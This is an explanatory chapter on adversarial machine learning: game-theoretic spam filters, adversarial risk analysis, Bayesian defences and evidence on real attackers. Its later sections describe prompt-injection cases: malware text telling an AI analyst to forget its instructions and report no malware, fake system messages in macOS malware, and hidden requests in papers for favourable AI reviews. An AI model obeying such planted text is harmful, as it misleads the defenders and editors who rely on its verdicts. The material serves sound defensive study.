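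Announced odds of 64% would let through less spam than 60% if the designer's cost estimates are right, but they leave almost no room for error. If disguising text costs the spammer 0.35 instead of 0.4, he profits more by switching to it, and 64% of the spam gets through. At 60%, he keeps disguising headers unless the cost of disguising text falls below 0.3. With this margin, about five percentage points more spam gets through than the 35% the designer could approach if she knew his costs exactly.

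Replying to a predicted attack, as Dalvi's adversary-aware filter does, gives the best result in the table but no protection if the prediction is wrong. It suits a designer who can see the current attack and change the filter again before the spammer adapts. If she can't update it that quickly but has a fair idea of his costs, announced odds with a margin are better. Even odds are safest if she knows nothing about his costs, because half the spam gets through whatever he does.

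## Common knowledge, and defenders who are unsure of the attacker

The equilibrium in the text-and-headers game requires each side to know the other's numbers and expect the other to act on them, because the designer works out her 65% from the spammer's costs and he works out his even split from her losses. Suppose he wrongly believes that she minds missing spam with disguised text twice as much as missing spam with disguised headers. He would then disguise text only a third of the time, and she could rely on text for every email and let through a third of the spam instead of half.

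Game theorists call the full requirement common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Suppose the designer secretly reads the spammer's accounts and learns that disguising text costs him 0.4. Both of them know this fact, but it isn't common knowledge, because he doesn't know that she knows it.

The extra layers of knowledge about the opponent matter because each one can reverse the best move. A spammer who knows he faces Dalvi's adversary-aware filter sends his original email undisguised, and a designer who expects this blocks the original email again. An equilibrium model assumes all the layers at once, which ends the series.

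### The objection to equilibrium models

Rios Insua and colleagues call these conditions untenable in security, where attackers hide their aims, and Naveiro and colleagues consider them unrealistic. Observing attackers doesn't necessarily help. When Brückner and colleagues tried to use the mail itself to estimate the senders' penalty for altering it, they found that almost any value fitted.

John Harsanyi partly solved this problem in the 1960s by showing how to analyse games in which the players have private information. Each player has a type, such as a spammer with low costs or one with high costs, and chance draws the types from a probability distribution. The designer no longer has to know which type of spammer she faces. In the standard version, however, the distribution is common knowledge. If she thinks that 30% of spammers have low costs, the spammer has to know that she thinks so,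 and she has to know that he knows. A spammer is unlikely to have that information, just as the designer is unlikely to know his costs.

How much this matters depends on the strategy. The designer who announced that her filter would rely on text 60% of the time only needed to know that disguising text lowered the spammer's payoff by at least 0.3. The spammer had to believe her announcement but didn't need to know anything about her losses. The objection is much more damaging to the Nash equilibrium, where an error by either side about the other's payoffs changes the outcome.

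### Worst-case training

Worst-case training doesn't need common knowledge, because its protection inside the permitted set S doesn't depend on what the attacker wants or believes. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, write that research on these attacks has mainly relied on game-theoretic ideas with strong common knowledge assumptions, "perhaps implicitly". That overstates what worst-case training assumes.

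A related objection does apply, because the designer has to choose S before training and may be unsure what belongs in it. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the spammer can change at most two words, a 25% chance that he can change five, and a 5% chance that he can change twenty. For worst-case training, she has to pick one of these numbers. If she picks two, there is a 30% chance that her guarantee doesn't cover the spammer. If she picks twenty, her filter has to ignore nearly everything that distinguishes spam from other mail, to guard against an attacker she thinks is unlikely.

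Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, make this criticism of worst-case training and propose a probability distribution over attacks instead. The designer can then give the twenty-word attacker a probability of 5% and decide how much legitimate mail she is willing to lose to stop him. But she gives up the worst-case guarantee, because a classifier that does well on average over the attacks she expects may do very badly against one of them.

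### One probability for the attacker

The simplest distribution has two types of spammer: one who never alters his mail, and one who uses the cheapest disguise whenever doing so is profitable. Suppose the designer assigns probability q to the second type.

She receives the email x', which contains both "agenda" and "thesis". Such emails make up 0.001 of legitimate mail. They make up 0.00082 of spam if nobody disguises anything, and about 0.0194 if every spammer does. Her estimate is therefore

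P(x' received | spam) = (1 − q) × 0.00082 + q × 0.0194

If both mistakes are equally bad and spam is as common as legitimate mail, she should switch from allowing x' to blocking it once this exceeds 0.001, which happens when q, the chance of an active attacker, is about 1%.

The defender can use the same calculation to classify the other three versions of the email. An active spammer would never send them, so they become less suspicious as q rises.

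| Email received | The designer blocks it if q is |
|---|---|
| Both words | above 1% |
| "agenda" only | below 63% |
| "thesis" only | below 73% |
| Neither word | below 92% |

Dalvi's adversary-aware filter corresponds to a q of 100%, so it passes the undisguised spam. A designer who puts q at 50% blocks all four versions, including the undisguised spam, but she also loses 0.004 of legitimate mail, compared with 0.003 for the plain filter and 0.001 for Dalvi's.

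### Forecasting the disguise

Adversarial risk analysis extends this from two types of spammer to as many as the designer can imagine. She describes the attacker's decision problem, puts probabilities on the parts she doesn't know, and solves it many times over. Gallego and colleagues apply the method to classifiers in roughly these steps:

1. Write down what the attacker would maximize. For the spammer, this is his gain from a delivered email, multiplied by the chance he gives the email of passing, minus the cost of the changes.
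2. Put a probability distribution on each unknown: his gain, his costs and his beliefs about the filter.
3. Draw one value for each unknown. This produces one fully specified imaginary attacker.
4. Find his best attack on a given original x.
5. Repeat with new draws. The share of draws that end in x' is an estimate of p(x'|x), the probability that he would turn x into x'.
6. Reverse this with Bayes' theorem to get p(x|x'), the probability that an item received as x' began as x.
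7. Classify by averaging over the possible originals.

Take the spam email with neither word, and suppose the spammer can send it as it is, add "agenda" and "thesis" at a cost of 2, or add "linguistics" at a cost of 3. Three draws might look like this (all the figures in this example are invented):

| Gain | Chance he gives the unaltered email | With "agenda" and "thesis" | With "linguistics" | His best choice |
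|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 80% | 70% | "agenda" and "thesis", worth 14 |
| 20 | 10% | 50% | 90% | "linguistics", worth 15 |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 90% | No change, worth 0.2 |

The second spammer goes to more trouble than he needs to because he is wrong about the filter. The third has too little to gain. The method therefore allows for attackers who are misinformed or weakly motivated, although each still makes the best choice given his beliefs and goals.

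Suppose that out of 1,000 simulated spammers, 600 add "agenda" and "thesis", 250 add "linguistics" and 150 change nothing. Then p(x'|x) is 0.6 for this original. Suppose it is 0.7 for the versions with only one of the two words, and 0.9 for spam that already contains both. The designer multiplies each probability by how common that original is, counting legitimate emails as unaltered, and finds that 54% of emails received as x' originally had neither word, 19% had only "thesis", 14% had only "agenda", and 13% were already x'.

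The ordinary filter puts the probability that these originals are spam at 92%, 79%, 73% and 45%. The weighted average is 81%, so the designer blocks the email if both mistakes are equally bad.

The average does not account for the fact that only spammers alter their mail in this example, so an email that began without the two words and arrived with them must be spam. If the designer tracks each original email's label as well as its words, the probability of spam rises from 81% to 93%. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, her threshold is about 85%, so she would deliver the email under the first calculation and block it under the second.

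With only four originals, she can do all this by hand. For larger problems, Gallego and colleagues use approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces the formula in step 6 with trial and error. The program draws an original from the clean data, draws an imaginary attacker, and simulates how he would alter the original. If the result matches the item received, or comes close enough, the program keeps the original. Otherwise it discards it and tries again. The originals it keeps are approximately a sample from p(x|x'). The program needs to be able to simulate an attack, but it doesn't need to calculate the attack's probability.

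### The malware experiment

In their 2020 preprint, Gallego and colleagues tested this on the programs described by 76 yes-or-no features. The simulated attacker could change one feature. In their comparison of defences, the undefended classifier correctly labelled 68% of unaltered programs and 52% of attacked ones. Adversarial risk analysis raised accuracy under attack to 66%, recovering 14 of the 16 percentage points lost.

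They also tried a heuristic that ignores the attacker's motive when guessing the original program. Its accuracy was 52%, no better than with no defence. Knowing that someone may have changed one feature apparently helped little without some idea of which feature he would want to change.

In this experiment, Gallego and colleagues centred the designer's probability distributions on the simulated attacker's true values, so she was unsure of him but right on average. A real designer might be confidently wrong, for example about what a successful infection is worth. The 66% is therefore best read as what the method can do with well-informed guesses.

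In the earlier spam experiments by Naveiro and colleagues, their method performed worse as they made the defender's information about the attacker less precise. It missed less spam than ordinary naive Bayes did on unaltered mail, but mainly when her information was good. These experiments tested imprecise information, but a wrong guess can do more harm than a vague one. When Ehrenberg and colleagues trained an image classifier for the wrong attacker motive, it scored almost 23 points lower than it did with worst-case training. Their designer had put all her probability on one group of motives, and would presumably have lost less by spreading it more widely.

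### Defence in use and defence in training

The method in the malware experiment runs when an item arrives and does not change the trained classifier. In the 2024 version, Gallego and colleagues present this as an initial procedure and say that large problems need a different approach, applied during training. The 2025 framework of Arce and colleagues covers both approaches.

Arce and colleagues use a classifier with Bayesian training, which produces a probability distribution over many sets of parameters θ rather than the single set that ordinary training produces. Each set is weighted by how well it explains the training data and how plausible it was beforehand, and the classifier averages the sets' predictions using these weights. They then model the attacker as a channel, a distribution p(x'|x, θ) over what he might turn x into. This distribution can depend on θ because the attacker may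 know the model.

In the reactive defence, the classifier receives x' and infers the original from it, as in the spam example. It uses the training items as candidate originals and weights each by how likely the channel is to turn it into x'. The offline version weights all sets of parameters equally, while the online version gives more weight to sets that make x' more probable. Both versions assume that the label depends only on the original features, so neither uses the fact that only some senders alter their mail as evidence about the label.

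In the proactive defence, the designer trains on attacked items drawn from the channel. She looks for parameters that make this quantity large:

ln p(θ) + Σ ln E[p(y | x', θ)]

The sum runs over the training items, and E averages over the attacks that the channel might make on each one. Afterwards, the classifier can process new items as quickly as an undefended Bayesian classifier, because it no longer has to reconstruct anything.

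Worst-case training is a special case. If the designer is certain that the attacker will make the most damaging permitted change, x*, the average has only one term, and the sum becomes Σ ln p(y | x*, θ). The usual loss is the negative of this logarithm. If she also has no prior preference among parameters and keeps only the best set, she minimizes the total loss under the worst permitted changes, which is the minimax objective.

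Randomized smoothing is another special case. This defence adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. It corresponds to the reactive defence with a single set of parameters, if the designer thinks that all originals are equally likely and that the attacker only adds Gaussian noise. Both assumptions sound unrealistic for a real attack. But smoothing also guarantees, with high probability, that no change up to a certain size will alter the classification, whether or not the change looks like noise. The Bayesian derivation explains the formula but not this guarantee, which is a reason to use smoothing.

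Arce and colleagues tested their defences on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table shows accuracy under two attacks, one using a single gradient step and the other using 50. Both could change an image by an L2 distance of up to 2.

| Defence | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training on one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
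| Proactive: one-step attacks plus random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Proactive: a mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Proactive: attacks generated by a second network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Reactive, offline | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Reactive, online | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The models in the second and third rows were both trained on equal numbers of clean images and images altered by one-step attacks. Adding noise to these attacks during training raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 14% to 67%. Arce and colleagues attribute the gain to modelling the defender's uncertainty about the attacker.

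Their comparison is too weak to show that the Bayesian defences beat worst-case training in general. Mądry and colleagues trained on multi-step attacks, because a network can learn to resist a single step without becoming robust to longer attacks. The version in the table trained only on single steps. It also did poorly against the attack it had trained on and lost 9 points on unaltered images, which suggests that the training hadn't worked well. The mixture had a further advantage because it included multi-step attacks like those in the test.

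The uncertainty in these experiments is also much narrower than the uncertainty behind the common knowledge objection. The channels vary the method of attack, its settings or the noise added to it, but none contains a distribution over what the attacker hopes to gain. A designer could include one by building a channel from simulated attackers like the spammers above, but the experiments provide little evidence about the value of reasoning from motives. The 2020 malware experiment provides better evidence about this.

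The reactive defences did best against the 50-step attack, but their probabilities were poor. On unaltered images, the undefended classifier gave the correct digit an average probability of 89% (a geometric mean, calculated from the reported scores), compared with about 3% for the online defence and 0.004% for the offline one. Both defences were usually right, so these low averages come from extreme confidence in their wrong answers. A filter designer who blocks mail only above 85% could not rely on such probabilities.

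### Fooling a Bayesian classifier

Some studies have suggested that Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty about their own parameters, have a natural resistance to attack even without a model of the attacker. This may be because an altered item is unusual, so different sets of parameters might classify it differently, and the classifier could then report high uncertainty.

A linear example shows why averaging over parameters may not help. Suppose a classifier averages over three equally plausible sets of weights, (0.5, −1, 2), (0.4, −1.2, 1.5) and (0.6, −0.9, 2.2). Each feature's weight has the same sign in all three sets, so an attacker who moves each feature by 0.1 in the right direction lowers the three scores by 0.35, 0.31 and 0.37. The average falls by 0.34, almost as much as the score from the first set. Attacks transfer from a surrogate to its target for the same reason.

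In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) designed attacks on both the predictions of Bayesian models and their stated uncertainty. The attacker only needs to sample from the model's predictions and follow an estimated gradient. One experiment tested a Bayesian network trained on MNIST digits. Without an attack, it was confident about digits and unsure about letters, as it should be. Changes to the digits with an L2 norm of 0.5 made it so unsure about them that its uncertainty became nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Making it confident about letters was harder, but changes of the same size also nearly removed the difference in uncertainty.

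This matters for any system that passes uncertain cases to a person. An attacker can make a foreign item look routine, or make so many ordinary items look doubtful that the staff can't check them all.

Another experiment modelled a winery that reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency, which predicts quality with a small Bayesian network. The true measurements implied an expected profit of about 1.4 in the experiment's units, and the winery wanted the agency's valuation to imply a profit of 3. Changing the measurements by a length of 0.5 was enough. With a change of length 0.7, chosen to raise both the predicted quality and the uncertainty, the predicted probability that the wine would score above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 90%.

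The winery didn't need full knowledge of the agency's model. An attacker with full knowledge reached the target of 3 with a change of length 0.5, and the table shows how far the winery's result was from 3 after a change of the same length.

| What the winery lacks | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| The network's design | Almost none |
| Four of the 11 features, the least informative ones | 0.43 |
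| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| Four of the 11 features, the most informative ones | 1.36 |

The study shows that accounting for uncertainty about parameters does not replace a model of the attacker. The classifier averages over explanations of its clean training data, none of which includes someone altering the input. The models are small, and the study doesn't establish that Bayesian networks are easier to fool than others.

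### Where the probabilities come from

The most obvious objection to adversarial risk analysis is that a designer who doesn't know the spammer's gain must instead specify a probability distribution for it, which she doesn't know either. She may be able to base it on records of earlier attacks, market prices like those Kireev and colleagues collected for fraud, or the opinions of people who investigate such crimes. Data on how attackers behave can narrow the distribution, but no such data exist for new kinds of attacker.

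The decision determines how accurate the distribution has to be. In the email example with equal penalties, any q from 1% to 100% gives the same verdict on x', so a rough guess is enough. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the verdict changes at a q of about 25%, and two reasonable designers could disagree about whether q is above or below that. With a penalty of 100, the designer should never block x', even if she is certain that every spammer disguises his mail. She can find these thresholds before she settles on a probability, and then refine only the guesses that affect a verdict.

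A vague distribution also represents the designer's uncertainty more honestly than a single figure does. Dalvi's filter needs one figure for the cost of adding "agenda", and a designer who enters 1 treats that figure as certain. But a distribution can also be overconfident. If every simulated spammer values a delivered email at between 15 and 25, the designer has ruled out a spammer who values it at 200, and running more simulations won't correct that.

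### Beliefs about beliefs

To simulate the spammer, the designer needs a distribution for his beliefs about her filter. An intelligent spammer bases those beliefs partly on what he thinks she expects him to do. Her expectations depend on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. She can't end this regress by assuming common knowledge, because she has given up that assumption.

Gallego and colleagues recognize the problem. In practice, the designer follows the regress for a step or two, then stops and uses a broad distribution where she has no more information. An attacker who reasons one step further than she did can exploit this.

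In the earlier example with two types of spammer and a q of 50%, the designer assumes that an active spammer believes he faces the plain filter. He would then always pick the lowest-cost disguise, which is adding "agenda" and "thesis", so she blocks that email. A spammer who has worked this out adds "linguistics" instead, at a cost of 3. Because no spammer in her model would do this, she estimates that such emails are 0.9 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and her filter lets this one through. The spammer earns 17, instead of the 18 he would have earned against the plain filter.

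The designer with 1,000 simulated spammers is better protected, because a quarter of them added "linguistics" after forming a mistaken idea of the filter. If that word, like the other two, appears in half of legitimate mail, she expects the email to be at least three times as common in spam, and with equal penalties she blocks it. Her distribution was broad enough to include what a spammer who anticipated her would do, although she never worked out that one might.

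This is a reason to make the distribution of beliefs broad, but a broad distribution helps only against disguises that some simulated attacker chooses. The filter treats an item with any other disguise as if it were unaltered. An attacker can search for these gaps by sending queries, without reasoning about what the designer thinks. Worst-case training leaves no such gaps inside S, which is its main advantage over a forecast.

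### Computing time

Reasoning backwards from an altered item quickly comes to require a lot of computation. A program with 76 yes-or-no features and at most one changed feature has 77 possible originals: itself and the 76 programs that differ from it in one feature. With up to two changes it has 2,927, and with up to four about 1.36 million. For each candidate, the designer has to simulate many attackers, and each attacker has to compare many possible changes. Approximate Bayesian computation avoids listing the candidates, but with more features it has to discard more draws before it finds one that matches. A looser standard for a match saves time but makes the answer less accurate.

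The reactive defences of Arce and colleagues need the whole training set while the classifier is in use. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a classifier that averages over 100 sets of parameters would evaluate 6 million combinations of image and parameter set to label one digit. Attacks that proceed in many steps usually have no formula for the probability that the channel turns one image into another, so evaluating even one combination may be infeasible. Arce and colleagues therefore concentrate on the proactive defences, which do most of the computation once, during training.

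The choice also affects how fast she can respond. If she learns that spammers' costs have fallen, a reactive defence can use the new figure for the next email, while a proactive one has to be retrained first. A reactive defence may be too slow for a filter that handles millions of messages a day, but an investigator with a few hundred suspicious transactions could wait several minutes for each.

### Clean training data

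All these calculations start from p(x), the distribution of items before anyone alters them. Gallego and colleagues estimate it from training data that they assume is untainted. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, by Rios Insua, Naveiro, Gallego and Poulos, also assumes clean training data. Dalvi's model needed the same assumption, and dropping common knowledge doesn't remove it.

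A designer rarely has such data once a filter has been in use for a while. Suppose all the spam in her archive already carries the easiest disguise. In the email example, she would find x' in about 0.0194 of spam and never see a spam email with neither word. An ordinary filter trained on this archive would correctly block x' without a model of the attacker. But it would pass the undisguised original, and adversarial risk analysis wouldn't correct this, because its simulation can only start from emails in the archive. The designer would also be forecasting disguises for emails that spammers had already disguised.

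The defender might look for mail from before the filter existed, but what spammers sell has changed since then. Or she could treat the archive as uncertain and use the same backward reasoning to infer which of its emails had been altered. She would then need to model past attackers and the filters they faced, as well as the present ones. Her forecast would still cover only evasion, not poisoning.

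## How real attackers compare with the model

Designers who forecast attacks need to know what attackers usually do, and even those who prepare for the best possible attack may wonder whether anyone would bother to make it. There is little evidence on either question, because criminals rarely publish their methods and companies say little about their defences. The available evidence suggests that real attackers do try to evade classifiers, but mostly with low-effort tricks and without knowing much about the classifier.

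### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at firms such as Meta and Norton, compared research on attacks with companies' experience. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

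They then asked a security company for its phishing detector's records. The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of a web page, including one for identifying logos and another for finding login forms. If the combined score is inconclusive, an analyst examines the page. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. The researchers started with 9,174 pages that had inconclusive scores, restricting themselves to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most.

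Two of the researchers went through these pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 had confused the detector simply because they looked unlike its training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. In the 100 suspicious pages, the researchers found these tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
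| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Using multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Adding background patterns | 8 |
| Obscuring the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. The phishers wanted people's login details. To choose these tactics, they only needed to suspect that software would try to read the page. Many of the tactics stop programs from extracting text from pictures, as spammers did with image spam. Finding out whether a tactic had worked was harder, because a phisher would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit his own page and wait to see whether it was added to the blocklist.

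The tricks partly worked by making the detector unsure, but uncertain pages still went to an analyst. The sample leaves out the most successful disguises, because pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless were not sent to an analyst. The researchers also picked the 100 pages by eye, and the small pixel changes that gradient methods can produce may not be visible in a screenshot.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of gradients, because an educated guess and a calculated change can look the same. They write that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. In a 2023 talk on the paper, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

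### Several defences in a row

The models in earlier sections mostly have one classifier and one decision. Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, has four layers:

1. Automation: is a program performing the action?
2. Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user, for example in how fast it posts?
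4. Application: does the post itself contain forbidden content, such as nudity?

Research papers typically attack the kind of classifier found in the fourth layer. As a made-up example, suppose each of the four layers independently stops half of a spammer's posts, so one in 16 gets through. If he disguises the content perfectly, he gets past the fourth layer, but the other three still stop all but one in eight posts.

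An attacker on Facebook also has trouble learning from his failures. Facebook usually doesn't reveal which layer of its defenses caught him, and it may respond differently to the same post on different occasions. It may remove the post, ban the account, ask for proof that he is human or wait to see what he does next. The query attacks of Lowd and Meek, by contrast, need a consistent label for each item.

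A spammer who posted rarely and imitated an ordinary user would be harder to detect, but each spam post earns very little, so he has to post conspicuously often to make money. In Dalvi's model, the spammer pays for each change to an email. On Facebook, disguising his behaviour also limits how much spam he can send, so the cost of altering each post can be far lower than the full cost of evasion, which includes the income he loses by posting less.

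Layered defenses don't guarantee security. In a 2020 contest, participants first submitted malware detectors, and attackers then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The best detector combined machine learning with signatures of known malware and a check for attackers who were probing it. It stopped 77% of the altered programs submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of theirs past every detector by repackaging them in a simple, well-known way.

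### The effort behind a successful attack

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs, which can be misleading, as a phishing contest in 2021 shows. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages got past seven detectors but still looked the same in a browser. They could submit as many pages as they liked, and each detector returned a probability that a page was phishing. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages, and the organizers ranked those teams by how many queries they had used.

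| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

The winning attack used about half as many queries as the third-place attack. But one person produced the third-place attack within 12 days, while the two winners finished on the last day. They said they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. They relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages work.

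The fourth team probably automated its search and used less human effort than one might expect from its query count. A criminal who can send queries freely would have good reason to prefer that team's method, since he gains nothing by doing weeks of skilled work to save queries. If each query risks exposing him, the winners' method looks better.

### The attacks that researchers study

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed research from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. About half of the 88 dealt with evasion. Images were the most common subject, in 63% of the papers, while only 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on systems in real use.

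Attackers presumably give costs more attention than researchers do. Apruzzese and colleagues found that over a quarter of the papers didn't mention costs, and only three gave a figure in money. Those figures covered expenses such as equipment and query fees, but not the attacker's time.

As a group, these papers reveal little about the systems that criminals most often face, although Apruzzese and colleagues don't think any of them is wrong, and testing a single image classifier is a legitimate experiment. Rahmati (2024) makes a related complaint that research threat models are too permissive towards attackers and too restrictive for defenders.

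### The access that outsiders have

Whether an attacker can use a classifier's gradients or send it thousands of queries depends partly on how much access companies give outsiders. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts between April and July 2023. About half had models in production.

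Full-knowledge evasion requires access to both the model and its inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. A larger share, 34.6%, gave outsiders the access needed for query attacks. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker would have to guess or use a surrogate model.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with 11 query attacks from an earlier review.

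| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume a moderate number of queries, while companies tend to allow either very few or an unlimited number. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of respondents allow at least 1,000 queries, which would be enough for most of the attacks in the table, although only 4.8% of respondents are in the same row as those attacks.

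Newer attacks also need fewer queries. The label-only attack of Liu, Zhang and colleagues often succeeded within 50 queries against an undefended image network, so it could work against some of the companies that allow fewer than 100, if their classifiers are as easy to fool as that network.

The survey is better evidence about AI in industry generally than about classifiers that criminals attack. Only 13.7% of respondents worked for cybersecurity companies. A company can keep strangers away from a model that forecasts its sales, but a spam filter has to accept mail from anyone. Respondents also described only the access they knew about, so the survey leaves out stolen models and unnoticed leaks. Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 6%, but that would apply to a random sample, and their respondents were volunteers.

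Limited access does not seem to be a deliberate defence either. Respondents who knew more about AI security were no more likely to restrict access to their models or limit queries. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend instead on the business model or the application. If so, a company could open its model to customers for commercial reasons without considering how this helps attackers.

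### Text addressed to the classifier

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains further cases, but many are weak evidence of what criminals do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from this catalogue and objects, among other things, that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. The researchers who got past Proofpoint's email filter by building a copy of it showed that the attack was possible, but they did not show that spammers use it.

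Attackers have a simpler option when the classifier is a language model. The model processes instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can insert an instruction into a file or an email, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It counts as evasion if it changes the model's verdict on an item without changing the item's true label. The attacker doesn't need gradients and doesn't have to keep the altered item within a set distance of the original.

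In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in the program containing instructions for an AI analyst to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had detected no malware. If a security product had relied on a model that followed these instructions, the program would have gone undetected. The attacker only needed to guess that a language model might read the code.

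The attempt failed. Check Point Research gave the program to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. The program looked unfinished, and its author may have been experimenting or joking. A Check Point consultant told The Stack that it fell far below the standard of a state-backed attacker. If the author did want to evade detection, he doesn't fit the formal models, which assume an attacker who optimizes and so would have tried the text on a few widely available language models first.

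A more elaborate attempt appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac malware that contains 38 fake system messages. According to TechRadar's *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts*, these include claims that the AI's login has expired and that the computer is running out of memory. SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The malware steals information, and the attackers would gain time if nobody analysed it.

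These messages are meant to make the model abandon its analysis, not call the file harmless. In the Berkeley taxonomy, this is closer to an availability attack than to ordinary evasion. If the company sends every failed analysis to a person, the attacker gains a delay, but if it lets the file through, the attacker gains as much as he would from a wrong label.

It is not known whether the messages have ever worked on a security company's system. Paganini (2026), in *macOS.Gaslight*, reports that scanners which inspect files without running them had not detected the malware at the time of writing. Such scanners generally don't follow written instructions, so their failure to detect it is not evidence that the messages fooled anything. The attackers had to know that analysts use language models and roughly what a system error looks like to one, but they didn't need a particular model's parameters.

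Hidden instructions have also turned up in academic papers. In July 2025 the news organization Nikkei reported finding 17 papers that contained requests for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine. They had put the requests in white letters or a tiny font, so that people would overlook them but a language model would still read them. Authors who meant the request seriously stood to gain a better review, and they only had to know that some reviewers have a language model do the review.

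Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* notes that many of the researchers who hid prompts in their papers seem to have copied the same one from one another. Their motives may have differed. One withdrew his paper, and another called the hidden text a defence against lazy reviewers.

This method can work. Organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later used it to catch reviewers who relied on AI. They hid instructions in papers telling language models to include telltale phrases in the review. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes the trap as effective. That makes it more plausible that a hidden request for praise could also succeed, but inserting a phrase is a smaller change than reversing a judgement. It is unclear whether the hidden text helped any of Nikkei's 17 papers, since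 reviewers who let a model write their review have little reason to admit it.

In *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, Schneier (2025) sees the practice as an extension of hiding instructions in CVs to fool AI systems that sort job applications. The earliest example of hidden text he recalls is a demonstration from early 2023, in which the researcher Mark Riedl convinced Bing that he was an expert on time travel.

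### What follows from the rarity of sophisticated attacks

Some researchers conclude from evidence like this that the usual models of attackers are unrealistic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes this view of systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients, that outsiders can't readily query such a system, and that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade one. It therefore concludes that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little in this field to justify the resources they need.

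The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and researchers see many crude evasions and hardly any sophisticated ones.
2. If sophisticated evasions were common, they would see more of them.
3. Sophisticated evasions are therefore rare.
4. A model in which the attacker knows the classifier and calculates his best reply is therefore unrealistic.

Premise 2 is doubtful because analysts are less likely to notice well-disguised pages. Suppose phishers put up 1,000 crude pages and 100 optimized ones in a month, and analysts notice 20% of the crude pages but 1% of the optimized ones. The analysts would see 200 crude pages and one optimized page, and would estimate the optimized share at about 0.5% when it is really about 9%. A sample of pages that a detector was unsure about may have this bias.

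Complaints from victims provide a partial check on premise 2. When a phishing page gets past the detector and steals passwords, some of the victims will complain, and the company can then examine the pages its detector missed. If many of those pages also used blurred logos, the premise would be much stronger. The phishing study did not include such pages, so it makes it plausible that sophisticated attacks are rare but does not establish it.

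Even if they are rare, 4 doesn't follow, because a calculating attacker uses the cheapest method that works. Suppose a phishing page costs $10 to put up and earns $100 if it succeeds. With a blurred logo it succeeds half the time, so the phisher makes an average of $40 per page. A program that optimizes the page against a surrogate raises the success rate to 90% and the average profit to $80 per page, but costs $500 to build. The phisher has to put up at least 13 pages for the program to be more profitable than blurring. A phisher who plans ten pages and blurs the logos behaves as Dalvi's cost-minimizing spammer would.

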